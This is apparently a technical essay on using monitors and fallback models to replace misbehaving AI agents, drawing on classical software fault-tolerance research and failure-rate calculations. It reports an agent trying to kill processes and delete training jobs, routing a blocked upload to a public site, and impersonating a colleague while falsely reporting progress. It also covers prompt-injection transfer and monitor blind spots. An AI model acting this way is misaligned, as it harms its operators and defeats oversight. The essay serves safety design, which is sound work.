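# Design Diversity and Fallback Models as a Repair for Misbehaving AI

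## What it means to replace an AI system that misbehaves

Engineers who put a computer in charge of something dangerous often keep a second system ready to take over. Airliners carry backup flight computers, and nuclear plants have separate shutdown systems. Since the 1970s, a branch of computer science called software fault tolerance has studied how to do this when the software may contain a design mistake, which a spare copy of the same program would repeat. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long jobs by running commands and using other software.

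Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company, which develops the Claude models. During a long session as a coding agent, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier that checks commands before they run flagged these actions in time. The job was then half done, and the agent working on it had just tried to do something destructive.

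When an action is blocked in Anthropic's product, the same agent usually continues the task. Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user, and a person starts approving actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The coding tool Cursor works similarly. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can narrow the action or pick another tool.

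Retrying takes little effort and may be enough to fix a slip, but it is a poor remedy for an agent whose whole plan is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the response did not remove the problem in any of those runs. Rolling the agent back to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures probably make retrying look worse than it is, since a sample of failed runs leaves out those that recovered well. Still, handing the work to something else might be worth the trouble in cases like those 56.

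### Terms

The *primary* is the AI system that normally does the work. The *monitor* watches the primary and raises the alarm. The *replacement* takes over after the alarm, and can be another model, a simple controller or a safe stop. In the Anthropic case, Claude was the primary and the classifier was the monitor. Claude had no replacement, because a person could take over the approvals but Claude would still be doing the work.

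A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can stop or wait without causing harm. A nuclear reactor has one because it can shut down, but an aircraft in mid-air does not. A coding agent can safely pause before a deletion, but perhaps not halfway through moving a live database. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also describes a *degraded mode*, in which a system that has partly failed still offers some of its services, such as slow or emergency service. Many replacements are in effect degraded modes that somebody planned in advance.

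A *fault* is a defect in a system, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour on a particular input. Avižienis and colleagues place the *error* between the two, as a wrong internal state that may or may not cause a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it.

An example from Wang and colleagues illustrates the failure, the error and the fault. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failure is that the agent never cloned the repository. The error is its belief that it had asked Alex. The fault is whatever in the model led it to treat renaming an account as a sensible step, which is not directly visible in any log.

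Two systems have *independent failures* when one system failing on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. Different faults do not guarantee independence. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two programs from a NASA experiment that had dissimilar faults in the module that detects broken sensors. Both were prone to fail when a sensor's status changed, so they failed together in bursts.

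### Three classical designs

*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1975, reprinted 1978) introduced the recovery block as a defence against leftover design mistakes, where earlier methods had dealt mainly with broken hardware. The program saves its state, runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries an alternative routine, repeating this until a result passes or the alternatives run out. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, change or delete one. It then checks that the output is in order, and runs the slow program if the check fails or the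 time runs out. The answer is therefore always right, whoever wrote the fast program. But sorting is an easy case, because checking the answer takes less work than producing it. Designers have to write a new acceptance test for every service, as Avižienis points out, and for much of what an AI agent does nobody knows how to write one. Restoring the state has limits too, since rolling back the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner would have left the account renamed.

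In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed in 1977, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input and the system outputs the majority answer, so it needs no acceptance test. The idea comes from hardware, where replicated circuits vote so that one broken part does no harm. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises the original argument that if each version fails rarely and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of versions grows. Voting requires outputs that a machine can compare. Two good repairs of the same bug seldom match line by line, so voting suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a command may run, better than a long piece of work. It also costs more to develop several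 versions. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) cites an overhead of 42% to 71%, from functional specification to system test, for one real system that used fault-tolerant software. Coding agents have since made extra versions cheap to write, but somebody still has to run and maintain them.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the simplex architecture as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in command. Sha justifies the design by arguing that people cannot always tell whether a control command is correct, but they can often tell whether the resulting state would still be safe, which is enough to decide when to switch. The safe controller need not do the same job as the one it replaces, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical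 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, in which complex new software normally flies the aircraft and a controller based on the older 747's control laws serves as the backup.

Recovery blocks and simplex systems switch to a replacement only when a check raises an alarm. If the acceptance test passes a bad result, or the monitor misses a dangerous command, the replacement never runs. N-version programming needs no alarm because it runs every version all the time, and the majority masks a lone error. The Airbus A320 combines the two approaches. As Powell and colleagues describe it, each flight control computer runs two differently designed programs that check each other. If the programs disagree, that computer is disconnected from the control surfaces and another takes over in a fixed order. If every computer fails, the pilots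 still have a limited manual backup. For a long agent job, with hundreds of steps and lasting effects, a design with an alarm is usually the practical choice, since running several models on every step multiplies the cost.

### What to put in the primary's place

| Replacement | What it protects against | What it costs | What it must not share with the primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently built model | Faults peculiar to the primary's training | A second capable model to pay for, test and keep current | Developer, base model and, as far as possible, training data |
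| Older or weaker model | Misuse of the newest abilities; bad habits that arrived with the latest training | Worse work, above all on hard tasks | The stage of training that introduced the fault |
| Simple controller | Any fault in the primary, but only for the property somebody has proved | Most of the job stays undone, and somebody must define "safe" exactly | Code, memory or credentials that the primary can change |
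| Safe stop | Further harm from the primary, if a safe state exists | The job stays unfinished | Control over the stop mechanism |
| Person | Cases that need authority, or knowledge from outside the system | Time and attention | A view of events that comes only from the primary |

The last column is easy to neglect. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between the two. In a flight computer, that mostly means keeping the programs apart in memory. An AI agent that can run commands might edit its backup's configuration file or use up the money in the account that pays for the backup, so for agents the requirement must also cover permissions and credentials.

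Of the replacements in the table, only an older or weaker model is already used at large scale in consumer AI products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request to a Fable model may go to a less capable Opus model in the same conversation. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported such switches in the middle of agent tasks.

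The evidence for relying on a person as the last resort is discouraging. Anthropic funded a study in which 1,053 professional testers approved commands during a coding session. Partway through, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the company's classifier. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The task also differs from taking over after an alarm, when a person knows that something is wrong. People seem to look harder at a few large questions than at a stream of small ones. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude proposes, though a rejection is not necessarily wise. This favours calling a person in rarely,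 and with a real decision to make.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Some misbehaviour is simply error, because the task is too hard for the primary model or the instructions are unclear. A replacement helps with hard tasks only if it fails on different inputs. An older or weaker model is therefore a doubtful choice, since it will often fail on the same problems as a stronger one. A replacement is even less likely to help when the instructions are unclear, because it usually receives the same ones. When Ron and colleagues had coding agents write many versions of one program, they traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous. No choice of second model can fix unclear instructions, but a person who can ask what they meant might be able to.

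Other misbehaviour comes from an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, which the agent reads and follows. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can do harm only if the system already has an internal vulnerability. A replacement therefore protects the job if it lacks that vulnerability or if, like a simple controller or a safe stop, it never reads the hidden instructions.

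Replacing a model with one from a different developer does not guarantee that the replacement will resist the same attacks. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tuned 72 attack scenarios on Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on other models. Without the extra classifier, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because the newer Claude models resist such attacks better in general. Anthropic gives no success rate for Opus 4.7 itself, so the test does not show how often an attack that beat the primary model would also beat its replacement. Two models that rarely fail together on ordinary work may still fail together on text that an attacker wrote to defeat both.

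The remaining kind is a tendency the primary learned in training, such as pressing on towards a goal after meeting a barrier. It can appear on many inputs, including easy ones, and retrying with the same model will probably reproduce it. An older model helps if it predates the tendency, and a model from another developer helps if its training did not reward the same behavior, though outsiders can seldom check this. A simple controller has no such tendencies, so it is the safest fallback when it can do enough of the job.

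It is rarely clear from a single incident which kind it is. Anthropic reports another session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. That could be a misjudgement about one website or a general habit of getting round obstacles. A sister model might do well if it was a misjudgement but repeat the behaviour if it was a habit. Since the designer has to pick the replacement before the incident, it makes sense to assume a general habit when the stakes are high.

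### The appeal of independence

Two systems that each fail once in 100 inputs would, if their failures were independent, fail together once in 10,000.

Adding a second system promises a hundredfold improvement, which very few engineering measures do, but only if the two systems fail independently. Bishop calls independence a much stronger assumption than the idea that separate teams will make different mistakes, and the evidence for it has been unfavorable. In the best-known test, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programs written by different people did not fail independently. When Ron and colleagues repeated the test with coding agents, two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where independence predicted about 115. Even so, a majority vote among three versions failed about a third as often as a single version did, so a second system can be worth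 adding even when failures are far from independent. The remaining sections examine whether it is valid to multiply the two systems' failure rates.

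## Calculating how much a replacement helps

Even if the original model and its replacement fail independently, multiplying their failure rates is not enough if a monitor controls when the replacement runs. The calculation must also include the monitor's errors.

### Adding up the cases

Suppose the primary fails on 1% of inputs. The monitor catches 90% of those failures, and it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the inputs that the primary handled correctly. The replacement fails on 2% of inputs overall. A wrong result can come out because the monitor missed the primary's failure, because the monitor caught it and the replacement then failed too, or because the monitor interrupted a primary that was doing fine and the replacement got the job wrong. No input can belong to two of these cases, so their probabilities add:

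total failure rate = p(1 − c) + p × c × f + (1 − p) × a × g

Here p is the primary's failure rate, c is the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and a is the share of the primary's correct outputs that the monitor flags by mistake. The replacement's failure rate is f on inputs where the primary failed and g on inputs where the primary was right.

| Wrong results per 10,000 inputs | Independent failures | Replacement fails on half of the primary's failures |
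|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the primary's failure | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor catches it, replacement fails too | 1.8 | 45 |
| False alarm, replacement fails | 4 | 3 |
| Total | about 16 (0.16%) | 58 (0.58%) |

The replacement fails on 200 inputs in 10,000 in both columns, but in the right-hand column the primary also fails on 50 of those inputs, and this halves the benefit of having a replacement. If the replacement failed on all 100 inputs where the primary fails, the total failure rate would be 1.02%, slightly worse than running the primary with no monitor.

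The conditional failure rate, f, therefore matters more than the average. The primary fails so rarely that f can be anywhere from 0 to 100% while the replacement's average failure rate stays at 2%, so f can hardly be estimated from an ordinary benchmark score. A much weaker replacement, wrong on 5% of all inputs but on only 10% of the primary's failures, would bring the total to 0.29%, half the figure in the right-hand column.

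The replacement's average failure rate still matters because of false alarms. In this example the monitor hands over 288 of 10,000 jobs, and 198 of those were going well. The arrangement beats the primary alone only if the replacement rescues more failed jobs than it spoils good ones, that is, if p × c × (1 − f) is larger than (1 − p) × a × g. The calculation also shows whether to spend money on the monitor or the replacement. With independent failures, most of the remaining wrong results are the ten that the monitor missed, which even a perfect replacement would not fix. In the right-hand column, most of them come from the replacement.

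For an AI agent, it is probably best to count a whole job as one input. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider the same choice for control software, which repeatedly reads its sensors and acts. They find it more practical to count a whole mission, such as a flight, than each cycle, although counting cycles looks more precise. Failures on successive cycles tend to cluster, and after an error two programs no longer have the same internal state. An agent's steps depend on each other in much the same way.

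### When the monitor shares a weakness

The right-hand column assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the replacement's failures. Suppose instead that the monitor and the replacement share a blind spot, perhaps because both run on the same model. The replacement would still fail on 50 of the primary's 100 failures, but the monitor's ten misses now all fall among those 50. The replacement therefore fails on 40 of the 90 jobs it receives after a real failure, instead of 45, and the total drops from 58 to 53.

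That means the replacement would also have failed on those ten inputs, so a better monitor that caught them would not have prevented any of the failures.

A shared blind spot does the most harm when the monitor also has to check the replacement. In the right-hand column of the table, the replacement produces 48 wrong results. If the monitor keeps watching after the switch and also catches 90% of these, about 43 can end in a safe stop. About 15 wrong results in 10,000 then go undetected, including the ten the monitor missed before the switch. If the monitor accepts everything the replacement does, all 58 go undetected.

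Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, make the same distinction for recovery blocks. When a shared fault makes both routines fail, the acceptance test rejects both results and the block delivers nothing, which they call a benign failure. When a routine shares a fault with the test, the block delivers a wrong result as if it were correct, which they call a catastrophic failure. Delivering nothing is benign only if the system has a safe state to stop in.

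The monitor's false alarms can also fall on inputs that the replacement gets wrong. In the extreme case, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the primary's output differs from what the replacement would have produced. Every output then matches the replacement's, so the combined system fails on 2% of inputs, twice as often as the primary alone.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, point out that a monitor's catch rate depends on which mistakes the primary makes, so it has no meaning until somebody specifies the primary. If a primary fails 100 times in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90 of those failures, ten get through. An upgrade might halve the failures to 50, but if the monitor catches only half of them, 25 get through. A team that swaps in a new model therefore has to measure the monitor's catch rate again.

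### Why separately built systems fail together

Assuming independence means setting f equal to the replacement's average failure rate. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this is nearly always too optimistic, even for programs whose developers never communicated.

They imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on it. Now draw two programs separately. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation, though, inputs arrive at random, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all of them. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

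joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The squared mean is the value expected under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of real tasks.

If two systems each have a failure probability of 0.001 on the same 90% of inputs and 0.1 on the other 10%, the mean difficulty is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. Under independence, they would fail together at the square of this rate, about 0.00012. Their actual joint failure rate is the mean of the squares, 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0010, which is about 8.4 times as high.

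When the primary fails, there is a 92% chance that the input was a hard one. The replacement's conditional failure rate on that input is therefore 9.2%, compared with its average of 1.1%. The rate is higher because the primary's failure is evidence about the input, not because either system has influenced the other.

The rarer the hard inputs, the larger the error from assuming independence. If all the failures fall on a small share of inputs, and those inputs are equally hard, the true joint failure rate is the independent prediction divided by that share. If hard inputs make up 1% of traffic, the true rate is 100 times the prediction. This is a problem for very reliable systems, because their few remaining failures may well be concentrated in a few unusual kinds of input.

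Eckhardt and Lee calculated how varying difficulty affects majority voting. For illustration, they assumed a population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, with no program failing on about 99% of inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five versions would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With varying difficulty, the rate fell by a factor of about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions instead of five. On inputs where more than half the population fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

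These calculations assume that the teams worked separately. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the model to influences that reach both teams, such as a correction to the specification or a common set of test cases. Such influences add another covariance term on each input, which can be positive or negative.

An extreme version of the example shows how large the term can get. Suppose the hard 10% of inputs are hard only because one sentence in the shared specification has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every program fails on all of those inputs, and otherwise none does. Each program still has a failure probability of 0.1 on these inputs, but the joint failure rate is now 1%, ten times higher than before. An error repeated throughout the training data of two language models could plausibly have the same effect.

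Weighting the monitor's catch rates by traffic is also misleading when inputs vary in difficulty. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the primary's failures on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones, and the traffic-weighted average is 95%. If 92% of the failures happen on hard inputs, the monitor catches only 63% of all failures. Popov and Strigini (2010) warn against this kind of averaging.

A second monitor may also help less than one would hope. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to checks that look for faults in a program. A fault that has escaped a check once is probably hard for that kind of check to find, so repeating the check finds fewer faults than it would if the two runs were independent. Adding a different kind of check can find more faults than independence would predict,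 if it is good at finding the faults that the first check tends to miss.

### When the two systems find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input the chance that both fail is now θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

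joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each system still fails with probability 0.1 on its hard tenth of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere, but no input is hard for both. The joint failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.00002, which is less than a fifth of the rate predicted by assuming independence. The replacement fails on 0.19% of the inputs where the primary fails, so it is more reliable on those inputs than on ordinary traffic.

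The table fills in the cases between. The last column puts each pair into the full arrangement, with the same monitor as before.

| Share of the primary's hard inputs that are also hard for the replacement | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence | Conditional failure rate | Whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.100% | 8.4 times | 9.2% | 0.22% |
| Half | 0.051% | 4.3 times | 4.7% | 0.18% |
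| A tenth | 0.012% | equal | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| None | 0.002% | 0.18 times | 0.19% | 0.13% |

If the two methods fail independently, their overlap is one tenth. A lower overlap requires methods whose weak spots coincide less often than chance would produce. The last column suggests that this is seldom worth pursuing. Reducing the overlap from full to one tenth lowers the total from 0.22% to 0.14%, but removing the rest lowers it by only another 0.01 percentage points, because by that point nearly all the remaining failures come from the monitor.

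Negative covariance is possible in principle, but Littlewood and colleagues (2001) see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. The only negative value they report comes from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors, while the programs in Knight and Leveson's test gave a positive one. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that two different methods will never have exactly the same difficulty function. If so, and if the methods are equally reliable, requiring the teams to use different methods should give better results than letting them use the same one, though nobody can say in advance how much better.

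The proviso about reliability matters because independent failures alone don't make a replacement better. A replacement with a 15% chance of failing on every input, independently of the primary, would fail on 15% of the inputs where the primary fails. A second system from the primary's own population would fail on only 9.2% of them.

With more than two systems, the best mix of methods depends on how the arrangement uses the systems. For an arrangement that fails only when every system fails, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, the designer should use all the available methods and spread the systems across them as evenly as possible. Five systems built with three methods, for example, should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for a majority vote among three systems, and mixing methods can make that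 vote less reliable.

### The effective number of votes

Recent work on panels of AI judges, in which several language models grade the same answer, often boils the dependence down to one figure, the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of systems and r the average correlation between their errors. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Each system scores 1 if it is wrong on an input and 0 if it is right. The derivation assumes that all systems have the same failure rate p and that any two have the same correlation r. Each score then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p), so the average of the n scores has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

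Five systems with a correlation (r) of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent votes. Adding more of the same kind never raises the number above 1/r, which is 2 here. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses this limit to explain why its panels of judges gain little beyond three members.

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging steadies the result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies directly to raw error rates only if the members' errors have equal variance. Estimating a majority's accuracy from effective votes takes a further step, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes by approximating the vote count with a normal curve. Such approximations are least accurate for the rare events that a safety case is about.

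A panel's effective number of votes also doesn't show whether the panel is better than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found no meaningful gain over the best single judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat each of its members.

For a handover the figure can be badly misleading. In the example where both systems share the same hard tenth of inputs, the correlation between their failures is only about 0.08. That makes 1.85 effective votes out of a possible 2, which sounds close to independent, and yet the joint failure rate is 8.4 times the independent prediction. When two systems have the same failure rate p, a more useful conversion is:

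conditional failure rate = p + r(1 − p)

For rare failures, this is roughly the average failure rate plus the correlation. A correlation of 0.08, though small compared with 1, is eight times a failure rate of 0.01. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture how the chance of failing together varies from input to input.

### From the average pair to the pair in hand

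Both difficulty models describe the average behavior of the pairs that a development process might produce, but a designer has one particular pair, which can differ greatly from that average. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) examines this difference.

The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues contains an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A program drawn at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs drawn separately fail together 0.37% of the time on average, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. But no individual pair has a joint failure rate of 0.37%. In 46% of the possible draws, the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, sometimes because they are the same program, and in another 42% they never fail together.

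Conversely, as Eckhardt and Lee remark, two particular versions may never fail together even if they come from a population in which independence holds on average, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. One good pair therefore does not prove that the method used to produce it will produce another.

The averages are still useful for an early decision, such as whether to make two teams use different methods. They may even underestimate the benefit of the second system, which partly protects against an unusually bad first one. In a hypothetical case from the review, adding a second version only halves the average failure rate, but it cuts the failure rate that a builder could promise with 99% confidence by a factor of ten.

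For a known pair, the joint failure rate is again the product of the two rates plus a covariance, but the covariance is now between these two systems' actual failures, and only testing can reveal it. A partial answer comes from measuring both systems' failure rates on each class of input, multiplying the two rates within each class, and averaging the products according to how often each class occurs. If the systems also tend to fail together within classes, which the review expects in most cases, the true joint rate is at least as high as this average. The average therefore sets an upper limit on the reliability anyone can claim for the pair, but does not show that the pair achieves it.

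An upper limit needs no assumption about dependence, because two systems can't fail together more often than the better of them fails alone. In the example with separate hard inputs, at least one system has a failure rate of 0.001 in every class. The joint failure rate is therefore at most 0.1%, and the conditional failure rate at most 9.2%. Without the classes, the same reasoning would allow a conditional rate of 100%. (For a replacement simple enough that it may have no faults at all, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a different kind of bound.)

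The model predicts 0.19% for that pair, and the gap between this and the guaranteed 9.2% is wide enough to change a decision. The way to narrow it is to run this replacement on inputs where this primary has failed.

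## What happened when many versions of one program were compared

Most of the evidence on whether separately built systems fail together comes from experiments in which many people each wrote a version of the same program. The experimenters ran every version on the same inputs and recorded which ones failed on each input, so they could count joint failures. In 2026 two research teams did the same with programs written by AI models.

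### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal without contact with one another. People usually cite the 1986 journal version.

The program is part of an imaginary missile defence system. It reads the positions of up to 100 radar points and tests them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then combines the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The six-page specification let the students choose their own algorithms. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values, and a version failed if any of them differed from the output of a reference program.

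The students tested their own work and then submitted it to an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson drew different inputs for each version, because a single set would have removed the faults that several versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs, drawn to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic use. Six versions never failed. The average version failed on about 700 inputs and the worst on 9,656. In 1,255 cases, two or more versions failed on the same input.

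To judge that last number, Knight and Leveson worked out how many joint failures independent versions would have produced. They calculated the chance that no version fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does, and subtracted both from 1. When failures are this rare, the answer is very close to the sum, over all 351 pairs of versions, of the product of the two failure rates. That sum has a convenient form:

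expected joint failures ≈ ((total failures)² − sum of squared failure counts) / (2 × number of inputs)

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) tabulates averages from which the failure count for nearly every version can be calculated. The 27 versions failed 18,855 times in all. The square of that total is about 355.5 million, and the squares of the individual counts add up to about 104.2 million, most of it from the worst version. Half the difference, divided by a million inputs, is about 126. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127.

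Even with independent failures, the count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √126, or 11.2. The test statistic, z, is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. Here it is (1,255 − 126) / 11.2, which Knight and Leveson give as 100.51. Anything above 2.58 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. With a million inputs, even a slight dependence would produce a large z, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, about ten, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

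### Where the shared failures came from

Some of the students made the same mistake about angles. Several launch conditions depend on the angle formed by three radar points. If the points lie on a straight line, the angle is 0 degrees when its vertex is at one end and 180 degrees when the vertex is in the middle. Some programs handled the first case but missed the second. Few random inputs contain such a line where it changes the answer, so a program with this fault could easily pass 200 tests.

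Other versions failed together because of faults that had nothing obvious in common, sometimes in unrelated parts of the program. Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that this puzzled them at first. They concluded that the failures were linked by what each program had to compute for a particular input, not by any particular faulty line.

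The launch task may also exaggerate the effect. As Bishop explains, a condition counts as met if any suitable group of radar points meets it. A program that gets one group wrong still gives the right answer if another group meets the condition. Its error shows only on inputs where no other group meets it, and those inputs are the same for every program.

Suppose two programs each make unrelated internal errors on 1% of inputs, and errors in either program are visible only on the same tenth of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. If those failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001%, which is ten times higher. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply joint failures in the launch task by 10 to 100. That would be enough to account for all the excess joint failures Knight and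 Leveson found, but the shared mistake about angles shows that masking was not the only cause.

In a later NASA experiment, 20 teams at four universities wrote software to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors. Bishop reports that taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the failure rate only fourfold on average compared with a single version, largely because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way. Masking can't explain these results, because this task hides few errors.

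Specification errors were the main source of shared faults in most of the early experiments. In an experiment on reactor protection software at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, they accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing is much better at finding coding slips than mistakes in the specification, because the tests are based on the same specification as the program.

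An unclear specification doesn't always make programs fail in the same way, though. In the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program, and every fault that remained came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one program each, because the teams had guessed differently, and two affected two programs each. Knight and Leveson maintained that their own specification was not to blame, since other people had reviewed it carefully and an earlier experiment had used it.

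### The dispute over the method

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected mainly that Knight and Leveson had not really tested the method. Avižienis said the two had used a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the versions in one of Kelly's experiments at UCLA had failed on 27%. They conceded that Kelly might have picked difficult inputs.

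The critics also thought the task was too small to leave room for diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with a 64-page specification for a flight control program that six UCLA teams had written. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification required particular algorithms and intermediate results, which left the UCLA teams with less to decide. Their argument seems stronger, since the UCLA report itself lists these constraints among the factors that limited diversity.

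Avižienis and Lyu pointed out that the UCLA teams had seldom made identical mistakes. The 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair, and the five found in later testing also included one. This doesn't show that the programs failed independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study also ran its programs on only 1,000 inputs and did not test for independence.

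Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is more relevant to safety. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Joseph argued that a system produces a wrong result only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that delivers no result has also failed. That is right for an aircraft, but where a safe state exists, disagreement between two wrong programs can trigger a stop. Disagreement would not have helped much in this experiment, because two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question are always identical. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the vote value by value, as the critics had suggested, the results were the same.

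Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and that conclusion has stood. The NASA experiment also rejected independence, and Kelly was in the group that reported it. But the critics were right that a careful process leaves fewer faults for the versions to share. Bishop describes a flight control experiment by Lyu and a colleague in which teams had to report problems with the specification and every team received each correction. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults.

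Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), provide the most favourable evidence. In 2002 they gave NASA's sensor task, with a corrected specification, to 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong. Thirty versions handled 100,000 random inputs without failing. The other four failed 4,731 times between them, and on 57 inputs two versions failed together. Independence predicts about 63 joint failures, calculated pair by pair from the failure counts, so the total was no higher than chance would produce. But one pair failed together 25 times, where independence predicts 8, and another pair never did, where it predicts 17.

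Cai and colleagues calculate that a vote among three versions was 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version. This estimate is too high because they assume that three versions are 11 times as reliable as two. They get that factor by dividing the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios, and when both versions in a pair fail together, the majority vote fails in all 32. The corrected average is 57 × 32 / 5,984, or about 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs. A single version averaged 139, so a vote among three is still about 460 times as reliable.

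Some mistakes seem to come from the task itself. Eleven NASA teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and so did four teams in Hong Kong, working 17 years later in a different programming language. Acceptance testing caught the Hong Kong teams' errors.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

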